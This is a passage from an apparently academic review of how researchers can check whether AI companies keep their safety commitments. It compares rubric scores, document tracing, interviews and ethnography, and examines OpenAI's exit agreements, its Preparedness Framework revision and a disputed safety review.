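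The Future of Life Institute says one purpose of the index is to put reputational pressure on companies. The evidence that this works is thin. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, but he has an interest in saying so. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2024) of an older index, which scored technology companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed companies and campaigners and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information to work with. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the companies behaved differently.

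### The same companies on three scales

The table gives the results for companies that appear in at least two of the three studies.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
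| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |

The order of the companies is fairly similar in all three columns, which is some reassurance that the scorers are not simply recording their own tastes. But the scores themselves differ, so a politician who wants to leave OpenAI alone can correctly quote 83%, and one who wants to regulate it can correctly quote 33%. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published evidence of the minimum steps that could count as keeping a vague promise, whereas Stelling and colleagues asked how close its policy came to the standards of the nuclear industry.

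Small differences in rank deserve little weight. Meta's framework scores one point higher than Google DeepMind's, which Stelling and colleagues attribute partly to Google DeepMind's frequent use of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's index ranks Google DeepMind's safety framework above Meta's, although the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The index's reviewers read later editions of the frameworks and made their own judgements.

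### What a criterion assumes

Researchers who prefer an ethnographic approach object that scorers who use fixed criteria decide what a commitment means before anyone has asked how the people bound by it understand it. Wang and colleagues' scores provide good examples. Meta maintained that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers disagreed, because they counted only information shared beyond what was public. Adobe got no point for advancing AI safety research, although it does research on fairness, because the scorers don't consider fairness research to be safety research. People in the field have argued for years about whether it is. An ethnographer would want to know what Adobe and the White House each thought they had agreed to, whereas the scorers had to choose one reading.

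The index has the same difficulty. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could take safety seriously and still think the ban is a bad idea. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. This may be true of some indicators, but openness doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

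Wang and colleagues have a reasonable defence. They tied each indicator to a verbatim excerpt from the commitments and released their evidence so that others could score it by different criteria. They are also frank about the weakest items. On protecting children, they gave Meta the point for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They doubted whether commitments this vague mean much. A company's own interpretation can't be the final test either, because the company could then avoid breaking any promise by deciding afterwards what it had promised.

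The ethnographers also complain that scorers treat non-disclosure as non-performance. In Wang and colleagues' study, a 0 means only that the search did not find enough public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone and scored close to zero on most of them. Companies can also have good reasons for secrecy. For example, explaining how a company watches for disloyal employees might help one avoid being caught.

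The scorers reply that accountability requires disclosure. The companies made these promises in public, partly to win the public's trust, and the public can't hold them to promises it can't check. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether even the safety claims that leading developers do make are accurate. Wang and colleagues add that each indicator on model weights was met by at least one company from public documents alone, so other companies could probably disclose more without endangering their security. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria for practices that they think companies ought to document. They regard any legal liability that detailed commitments create as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

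This is a good argument about who should bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't make a score of 0 evidence that a company did nothing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reviewers struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Someone who reads that Amazon scored 0 for insider threat detection will probably conclude that Amazon has no such programme. High scores can mislead too, because all three studies largely take companies' documents at face value. A company can therefore improve its score by writing more, even if its staff do nothing new.

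### Following findings to the companies' replies

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined whether companies act when outside evaluators find something dangerous in a model. They started from the evaluators' warnings instead of the companies' promises.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They kept 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

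A response to one of the 179 findings counted as "specific and proportionate" only if the company had publicly documented a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The study found no such response to 154 of these findings, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

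The study combines scoring and tracing. Like the other scorers, the Belfer Center researchers fixed their definitions in advance, sorted every case by the same rules and reported a percentage. But they scored connections between documents in different organisations, with an evaluator's report at one end and a company's announcement or a government's action at the other. They required explicit attribution, much as a tracer prefers direct quotation to a shared topic. They also judged the force of the uptake by separating binding action from other kinds.

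This design deals with the objection about meaning better than the designs of the other three studies. Because the companies' own frameworks helped determine what counted as a hazard, a company can't easily complain that its critics invented the standard.

The study is at least as vulnerable to non-disclosure. If a company fixed a flaw quietly, or credited its own testers, the finding is among the 154. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently, which is as much as their data can support. The 449 reports may also be unrepresentative. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess and what they release, so the reports could omit problems that companies fixed before anyone published them or preferred to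 keep private.

Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes. If companies had to answer every serious finding in writing, researchers could spend less time guessing what a missing reply means.

Counting can't show why 25 of the findings got a documented response. Those flaws may have been easy to fix, the evaluators may have had a good relationship with the company, or a journalist may have asked about them. A tracer could take a few of the 25 and a few of the 154 and follow each through the surviving documents. The one case of binding action would be a good place to start.

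## The case for asking and watching people

Document tracers and rubric scorers both depend on what organisations choose to write down. Researchers who prefer to interview or observe people point out that an organisation can benefit from having a policy whether or not anybody follows it. If an AI company publishes a safety framework that reassures its customers and regulators, it has already got much of what it wanted. Outsiders can't tell from a closer reading of the framework whether the company's engineers work differently afterwards.

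### Policies that keep up appearances

The best-known explanation of this gap comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a sociology paper on why modern organisations have so many formal offices, programmes and procedures. Researchers kept finding that people broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented, which didn't fit the usual explanation that these structures help to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan argued that society comes to expect certain features of any proper organisation, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They argued that organisations with these features gain legitimacy and resources, and are more likely to survive, even if the features do nothing for the work.

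The adopted features cost money, general rules fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation that enforced all of them strictly would mostly produce a public record of its own inconsistency. So it decouples its formal structure from its daily work by keeping the structure, letting staff do the job in whatever way is practical, and avoiding close inspection. According to Meyer and Rowan, signs of this include vague goals, managers who leave the work to professionals, and missing data on results. They give the example of hospitals, which aim to treat patients rather than cure them. A company that promises to "assess" a risk, without saying how low the risk must be, has set itself a similar goal.

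This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations generally assume their colleagues are doing their jobs, and that this good faith can be sincere. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often assume the same, because checking would be more trouble. This is a problem for interviewers too, since a manager who tells them that the company follows its safety framework may believe it without ever having checked.

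Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces, as in schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units. AI safety is probably similar, since an outsider who sees no catastrophe can't tell whether a company's safeguards worked or were never needed.

They also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ in practice. If that is true of AI companies, staff at two companies could act very differently even if the companies' frameworks got the same rubric score. But the article is theoretical and doesn't measure how common decoupling is, so a researcher can't assume that any particular company's policy is for show.

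### When the policy becomes the achievement

Britain's Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000 required public bodies to promote racial equality, and universities had to write policies on it. Ahmed (2006), in *The Nonperformativity of Antiracism*, studied what came of the policies. She interviewed staff responsible for diversity at ten universities, analysed documents and drew on her own experience of helping to write a policy.

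Ahmed started from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a performative, an utterance that does what it says. Someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances has made a promise. She argued that the universities' statements of commitment read like performatives but didn't commit the universities to anything, and she called them "nonperformatives". In her view they could even obstruct action, because a university that has declared its opposition to racism can use the declaration to dismiss a complaint. For example, when international students complained of racism at one college, a spokeswoman denied the charge and said the college prided itself on its pastoral care.

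Ahmed's team wrote a policy that described racism and inequality at its university. A national body that reviewed such policies praised it, and the vice-chancellor congratulated the staff on their performance. At another stage of the research, a practitioner told her that "you end up doing the document rather than doing the doing". An AI company could similarly answer an employee's warning by citing its framework, or the high score that some researchers had given it.

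However, Ahmed's interviewees also found the statements useful. One referred colleagues to them when dealing with possible racism, arguing that the university had taken a position and they worked for it. Ahmed concluded that even an inaccurate statement can help people expose the gap between what an organisation says and what it does. She recommended both following texts around and talking to the people who use them, so her work also supports document tracing.

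One of her examples also shows that documents can reveal decoupling. The practitioner who worried about "doing the document" worked at a university whose policies had won praise from official reviewers. When the same reviewers later examined its plans for carrying out the policies, they found serious problems, including delays. A tracer would have missed these problems by reading only the policies, but might have found them by also reading the implementation plans and the reviewers' comments.

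### Whether to trust what people say

Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argue in *Talk Is Cheap* that asking people has much the same weakness as reading policies, because what people say is often a poor predictor of what they do. They call it the "attitudinal fallacy" to infer how someone behaves in a situation from what they have said. They reason that people work out what things mean and what to do together, in a particular context, whereas a self-report comes from one person at a distance from the events. They therefore prefer ethnography for explaining behaviour.

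A safety engineer might tell an interviewer in March that she would never approve a model that failed its biological-weapons test. In June, a model fails the test four days before launch. Her manager doubts the test, a colleague suggests rerunning it with different settings, and nobody else objects. She approves the release. She wasn't necessarily lying in March, but the interviewer would have been wrong to report that the company had an effective check.

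In *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, Lamont and Swidler (2014) reply that interviews shouldn't be judged only by how well they predict behaviour. They use interviews to learn how people classify the world, what they imagine and what sort of person they want to be, much of which an observer never sees. An observer can also miss facts that affect how people act, such as whether they have relatives who would help in an emergency. Someone watching the June meeting would see the engineer approve the release but wouldn't know whether she had changed her mind or was afraid of losing her job.

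Swidler studied how Americans think about love by giving people short hypothetical cases and challenging their reasoning. She wanted to learn the range of ideas they could draw on, rather than find one true opinion. She found that people thought about love in one way when deciding whether to commit themselves and in another when keeping a relationship going. A researcher could use this method with staff at several AI companies by describing a failed safety test and asking what would be a good reason to delay the launch. The answers wouldn't predict what any company would do, but it would be useful to learn if staff at one company struggled to think of a reason their managers would accept.

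Lamont and Swidler also think interviews make it easier to plan comparisons. An interviewer can choose matched groups in advance, whereas an ethnographer depends more on who will let her in and whom she happens to meet. They concede that people give inaccurate answers, citing research in Africa in which women exaggerated their poverty and men exaggerated their wealth. They also admit that interviews alone could not explain the institutions behind people's answers; Swidler, for example, needed historical studies to understand marriage.

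*Interviews and Inference* (Tavory 2020) reports that the dispute led to a rare surge of interest among American sociologists in what researchers can infer from interviews. For safety commitments, Jerolmack and Khan's warning applies to claims about conduct, such as the claim that a company would delay a launch after a failed test. But researchers have to ask engineers what they take "as appropriate" to mean, and for claims of that kind Lamont and Swidler's defence is convincing.

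### Risk scores in court

Courts provide some of the clearest evidence about documents that officials are supposed to use. Many courts have tools that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, has studied what people do with these scores. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and began studying one French and three American criminal courts in 2015. She also interviewed judges, lawyers, probation officers and journalists.

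Managers in journalism and criminal justice liked to describe their organisations as modern and data-driven. But some journalists avoided the software that counted their readers, and many judges and prosecutors didn't use the risk scores. Some court staff doubted the tools' reliability because for-profit companies had made them.

Christin did the courtroom study in which risk scores sat near the bottom of judges' piles of papers. Her fieldwork was in an urban area she calls Marcy County, in a southern US state. Data & Society recounts that people there often didn't mention the scores in court. A researcher with only the case file could have found the score and assumed that the judge had taken it into account. Observation also has a limit, since a judge might read a score before the hearing, be influenced by it and never mention it.

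*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) studies a different tool, which Pennsylvania introduced in 2020 to inform sentencing, and reports that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool's recommendations. The study points to organisational causes, including differences between counties in their norms for investigations before sentencing. A dislike of algorithms doesn't seem to explain the judges' behaviour, since even firm supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool. If engineers ignore a safety framework, they may likewise have nothing against safety, and the framework may require a report that nobody in their part of the company produces.

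Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used risk scores selectively, invoking them in some pretrial hearings to legitimise punitive decisions. A manager could use a safety framework in the same way, citing it when it supports a decision she has already made and leaving it out otherwise. A mention of the framework in the minutes of a release meeting would then be weak evidence that it had influenced the release.

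### Inside technology companies

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked people inside technology companies how far their work on AI ethics changed products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people from eight companies for 30 to 60 minutes each. The participants were mainly engineers, product managers and researchers, and their work included measuring harms, auditing products internally and attacking models to find weaknesses. Half came from social media companies. The study therefore covers the technology industry in general, and some of the work it describes, such as making sure a platform treats different groups of users fairly, has little to do with frontier safety frameworks.

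The participants had often set up procedures. Some companies required teams to document a product's risks and pass several reviews before releasing it. But the procedures frequently did not change the product. One scientist, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, recalled what the ethics team heard three months before a major launch: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." This company would probably have scored well on a rubric that gave credit for guidelines and release procedures.

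Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measurements don't delay a launch or remove a feature. One team got a fairness measure built into the company's testing platform, but a participant said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Companies already knew about some of the faults that dominated the news after their generative AI products were released, but had not made fixing them a priority.

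Participants had more success when they could point to a law. One said that a single lawyer calling something a regulatory requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives. This is good evidence for paying attention to how binding a document is when tracing it, since a statutory duty could achieve what the company's own principles could not. However, some teams moved so much of their effort to legal compliance that they neglected other problems.

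The study also found signs that internal documents could influence decisions and were not always a formality. Participants at companies with established reviews said that senior leaders read the documentation closely and asked about results that might be cherry-picked.

The study's main weakness is that the ethics staff often admitted they knew little about how product teams made their final decisions. Ahlawat and colleagues did not recruit from legal and policy teams, and they focused on ethics staff rather than the product managers who overruled them. A product manager might have described the same launch as a reasonable compromise. The interviews are good evidence that ethics staff lacked authority, but weaker evidence of why a particular product was launched unchanged.

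*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) looks at how people write and use technical records. It reviews 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI data, models and systems, and 22 empirical studies, some from the same papers as the frameworks. Staff who were short of time copied text from the records of other systems or left questions unanswered. Many felt that good documentation would do little to help them get promoted. One of the studies found evaluation results in fewer than 30% of public model cards, which are short reports on a model's intended uses and performance.

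The intended readers of the documentation often skimmed it and then asked for a meeting. In one experiment, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, but practitioners both with and without it struggled to turn their concerns into a plan. Winecoff and Bogen conclude that there are plausible accounts of how documentation could improve governance, but limited direct evidence that it does.

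Their list classes only seven of the studies as research on practitioners in their real working environments. The others studied people in controlled settings or examined published documents. One of the seven is *Minimum Viable Ethics*, which Winecoff co-wrote, so the two papers partly use the same interviews. Some of the faults they describe can also be found without interviews. For example, if a system card contains a passage about a different product, a tracer can find the original and show that somebody copied it.

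### Recording decisions as developers make them

*Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (Wu, 2024), a paper on checking AI projects against ethical principles, objects that researchers usually get interviews and documents only after the important choices have been made. One of its examples is an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, in which an outside auditor turned the company's published principles into checkable statements, then looked for supporting evidence in interviews and company documents. Wu argues that this kind of audit can miss the options developers rejected and their reasons, because people tend to tidy up their account of a project once it is finished.

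Wu proposes that auditors also use "ethnographic audit trails", which record developers' practices as they work. To show what an observer could learn, Wu studied a small AI lab in Belgrade from October to December 2023. The lab, which belongs to a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats, was building a system to transcribe and summarise international conferences. Wu visited twice, joined online meetings, examined code and interviewed staff to check interpretations of their actions.

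An observer in a frontier lab could learn a team's reasons for choosing one danger threshold over another, which might never appear in the published framework. But Wu picked a lab that would give sufficient access, and a frontier company has more secrets to protect. Wu also observed only about three months of a development process that had lasted more than two years, and reported three episodes. A researcher who spent three months at a frontier company might not see a model fail a safety test.

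The audit trail would itself be a document, and developers who knew outsiders would read it might be more careful about what they said in front of the observer. They might also take the safety rules more seriously during the visit, which would be good for safety but misleading about normal practice.

### Surveys of experts and staff

A survey could show whether the experiences of a few interviewees are common. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what leading AI labs should do. Several measures each had 98% agreement, including risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by third parties.

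The survey is a useful record of expert opinion shortly before the first frontier safety frameworks appeared. But its questions were about what labs should do, so it can't show that any lab did those things. The researchers also chose which experts to survey, so the 98% is not an estimate of opinion among AI company staff.

No public survey appears to have asked a representative group of staff at frontier companies whether they follow their employers' frameworks. The AI Safety Index questionnaire went to companies, so it collected official answers. Ahlawat and colleagues considered a large survey of AI ethics staff impractical because the field was small and the work varied so much by context. A survey of frontier staff would probably be most informative if it asked about events rather than attitudes, such as whether the respondent had seen a failed test delay a release in the past year.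 Even an anonymous answer might identify somebody if, for example, it described a meeting that only six people attended.

### Who is free to talk

Few people know a frontier company's release decisions well, and confidentiality agreements may forbid them to discuss what they know. Researchers may have to rely on former employees, who can sometimes speak more freely but may have left because they disagreed with the company. Those who volunteer may also know one another. Ahlawat and colleagues found participants through LinkedIn, personal networks, online groups and referrals from earlier interviewees. That was a sensible way to reach a small profession, but it can produce a group with similar complaints.

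Anonymity is a particular problem for anyone studying commitments. Many of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants wanted to keep their company or team private, and some lost their jobs before the study or after their interviews. The researchers published no table linking participants to companies, so readers cannot compare the story of the three-month deadline with that company's own policy to work out which commitment, if any, the company had broken.

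Official access to a company brings a different problem, because managers can choose who speaks and prepare them. One personnel director told Ahmed that university administrators had become good at showing auditors that they were following processes. An interviewer can make rehearsed answers less useful by asking about a particular launch and requesting the checklist or report that staff used at the time. Researchers have had better access to some other organisations that shape commitments, including the European committee that drafts AI standards.

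People who speak freely can still be wrong about the past. Lamont and Swidler warn that when people recount their lives from the present backwards, events seem more coherent and inevitable than they were. Somebody describing a launch that went well may remember a careful review and forget the argument that preceded it. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners often forget relevant details of their own systems unless they record them during development, so an interviewer who arrives two years later should ask to see any notes made at the time.

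## Where written records and people's accounts disagree

An interviewer may ask to see notes made at the time because they could contradict what she has just heard. Cases where written records and people's accounts conflict are a good test of whether documents reveal what people leave out. Most of the well-documented cases in frontier AI concern OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Former employees leaked some of its documents in 2024. Then a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and later started its rival xAI, made emails, diary entries and sworn testimony public.

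### The exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it. The agreement lasted for life and barred them from even admitting that it existed, according to the Vox passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. The agreement covered many of the people best placed to say whether OpenAI was keeping its safety commitments, and a researcher who wrote to them and got no reply would not have known why.

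OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in response the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that its exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling it. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Gizmodo reported that within days Vox had obtained company papers signed by Altman and other senior executives, which put in doubt his claim that he had not known.

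One of the leaked documents was a letter telling departing employees they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer by the time of the leak, had signed it. Altman's signature was on the incorporation documents of the company that holds employees' equity, dated 10 April 2023. Those documents let the company cancel a former employee's equity in several circumstances and decide who could sell.

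Altman's signature is good evidence that he authorised these powers but weaker evidence that he knew about them, because chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have drafted. Freeman and Maybin describe this as the difference between authoring a document and writing it. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. His account is harder to reconcile with the papers, because the letter he signed stated the condition plainly.

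The papers did not contradict Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, but they showed how staff used the possibility of losing it to press employees to sign. Some employees had seven days to sign, and when one asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another employee hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him that he would be unable to take part in future share sales. OpenAI is a private company, so these sales were the main way for staff to turn their equity into money. Someone who had read only Altman's apology could have thought the threat was a forgotten clause that nobody used.

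A researcher who had interviewed only OpenAI's leaders would have concluded that the company had made an embarrassing mistake in its paperwork. Former employees would have described the pressure, but only if they were willing to risk their equity. Public documents would have shown almost nothing. The internal papers were conclusive about the terms, the deadlines and the signatures, but they became public only because former employees gave them to a journalist, so the case doesn't simply show that documents are better evidence than people.

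In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor. His declaration adds another witness's account but does not settle what Altman knew. An email in which Altman discussed the clause would be much stronger evidence than either the signature or the declaration.

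In response to the leak, OpenAI said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. This should have made later interviews easier, although people may still have had confidentiality duties or been wary of a company that had threatened them.

### A change missing from the list of changes

The first edition of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, came out in December 2023 and committed the company to testing "fine-tuned versions" of its models. Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose, and testers can use it to find out how dangerous a model might become if somebody trained it to do harm. A model that does badly on a biological-weapons test in its released form may do much better after such training.

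OpenAI published the second edition of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, compared the editions and wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). He reported that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models unless it planned to release the models' weights, and that its list of changes didn't mention this.

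The new wording also gives the company more discretion. CyberScoop quotes the framework as now covering "any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't cover. Somebody at OpenAI must therefore judge whether a model could plausibly reach such a threshold before deciding whether to test it. That may be a sensible way to avoid repeating tests on minor updates, but it makes a breach harder to identify.

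The second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a change log in an appendix and a box in the main text explaining why one of its risk categories changed, so that AI self-improvement is now tracked separately from other kinds of autonomy. This gave readers some reason to expect the document to explain its changes, but anyone who trusted the explanations to be complete would have missed the change that Adler found. The omission doesn't prove concealment, since the drafters may have thought the change minor or forgotten it.

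Adler said he was "overall happy" to see the update, which had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required. Quoting only his first remark would give a poor idea of his opinion. Other readers praised the update's clearer risk categories.

Another comparison, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, identifies different weaknesses, including a vague threshold for dangerous cybersecurity abilities and uncertainty about how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide. Careful readers of the same two editions can therefore find different problems. Adler's years of safety work at the company presumably helped him see that the words about fine-tuning mattered.

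Neither edition says whether OpenAI had been running the fine-tuned tests. If it had, the revision may have ended a useful check, but if it hadn't, the revision removed a case of decoupling by lowering the policy to match practice. To find out, a tracer would need test records or an interview with someone who ran the evaluations. The reason for the change is also uncertain. The framework's introduction says that more frequent releases require evaluations that can keep up, which would fit a decision to drop slow tests, but it doesn't give this as the reason.

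In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. If a model reaches that level, the 2025 edition requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. This timing is a good reason to compare the halt clause in the two editions closely, as one would with Anthropic's 2026 policy revision. It isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted to escape the clause, because a company facing a new danger may also need better rules.

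People also disagreed that month about whether the team named in the original policy still existed. The December 2023 framework assigned the Preparedness team the technical work, including evaluations and regular reports to an internal safety group. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI said that it remained. Both could be partly right if the company moved staff elsewhere and kept a smaller team under the old name. The policy can't settle this because assigning work to a team doesn't show who works there. Staff lists from June and August would be more useful than another statement from either side.

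### Sworn testimony about a safety review

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had improperly abandoned its charitable purpose and become a for-profit company. The case produced a large documentary record, and The Verge (2026) kept a running list of the trial exhibits. They include a June 2015 email exchange in which Altman proposed a five-part plan involving an AI lab. Such emails can help a historian date the founders' intentions, but they are of little use for finding out whether OpenAI followed its release rules several years later.

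The most relevant evidence on that question is the recorded deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had concluded that a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that she checked with Kwon, then general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026) reports that she answered "no" when lawyers asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth.

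Public documents gave little sign of such a dispute. In its reply to the British government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. The companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. Models that crossed agreed capability thresholds would get a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". A tracer could have learned from this reply that the review existed and what triggered it, but not that executives disagreed over whether a particular model needed one.

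Murati's testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous remark, because she gave it under oath and described checking the claim at the time. But she is only one witness, she now runs another AI company, and she had broader complaints about Altman, whom she described as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). The news stories about her deposition don't corroborate one another, since they all repeat the same testimony. A written copy of the legal advice would show whether Altman's statement was accurate, but perhaps not whether he believed it, since he may have misunderstood the advice.

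The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding whether OpenAI had followed its safety procedures. The judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to SecurityWeek. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), nobody had presented a decisive document after two weeks of testimony, and the case had become a contest over character. This is awkward for document tracers because the lawyers had obtained far more internal material than any researcher is likely to see, yet the best public evidence about a disputed safety review was still one executive's memory of what two others had told her.

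### The GPT-4 test in India

In a case involving the same safety board, people corrected the public record. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of a group of insiders who spoke to the New York Times, disclosed in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes the newspaper's report of the group's wider complaints, including those about the agreements OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign. If those agreements had worked as written, he might not have told the public about the test.

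Some of OpenAI's directors already knew about the deployment in India. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, it was one of the warning signs that led the board to fire Altman briefly in November 2023. At the time, the board said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A researcher who collected every official statement that month would have read the accusation without learning that the deployment was an example.

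Microsoft's description of the safety board came out after the test. Anyone who relied on it would reasonably have assumed that GPT-4 had been reviewed before members of the public used it. The wording might allow for the test, because Microsoft could argue that a limited trial is neither a first release nor a downstream deployment. Readers also can't tell from the statement whether the same thresholds applied when the test began. So a tracer who knew about the test would still need to find the rules in force at the time before calling it a breach.

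Internal documents might have revealed the test, but the safety board's file of approvals would not have been enough, because it would contain nothing about a model that nobody had submitted. A researcher would have to compare that file with a separate record of what Microsoft had deployed in India, and she would have little reason to ask for that record until someone mentioned the test.

On another occasion, a list of approvals could have shown that the directors had been misinformed. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. A researcher who interviewed Toner in between could have received an honest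 but wrong answer. Senior people aren't necessarily well informed about their own organisation. Toner has also said that the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Fortune, 2024).

### What leaks and lawsuits leave out

These cases don't show how often documents and people disagree. Employees have little reason to leak a memo showing that a safety review happened on time. Lawyers look for material that helps their clients, and journalists are more likely to publish a contradiction than a confirmation. If OpenAI had kept a hundred other procedural promises without dispute, the public record would probably look much the same. The cases are concentrated on OpenAI partly because of who happened to leak and who sued, so they don't show that its records are less reliable than its competitors'.

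Court records contain answers to the questions that lawyers chose to ask. TechCrunch reported that during the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyers got a witness named Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Musk had tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Campbell's answer is a poor basis for ranking the two companies because she was a former OpenAI employee speculating about a company whose procedures she may never have seen.

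Nolan (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", in which two nonprofit watchdogs brought together legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. A collection like this saves researchers a lot of searching, but they still need to check where each entry came from, because a newspaper story and a legal filing may both rely on the same former employee and so amount to one witness.

A fairer test would start with ordinary events. A researcher could request the same approval record for every model a company released in a given year, interview someone who worked on each launch, and count how often the records and the accounts agreed. No company is likely to give an academic that access voluntarily, so a regulator or an auditor with legal powers may have to run the test.

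In these four cases, documents were better evidence of wording, dates and signatures, while people's accounts were better evidence of a skipped review and of what one executive had told another. The division isn't strict, because people supplied the most important documents about the exit agreements, and a written approval could have corrected what OpenAI's directors believed. The revised framework is the only case in which public documents were enough to reveal the problem. The table shows what each method could have contributed. Its survey column is the most speculative because no published survey appears to have covered any of these events.

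| Case | Survey | Interview | Public documents | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
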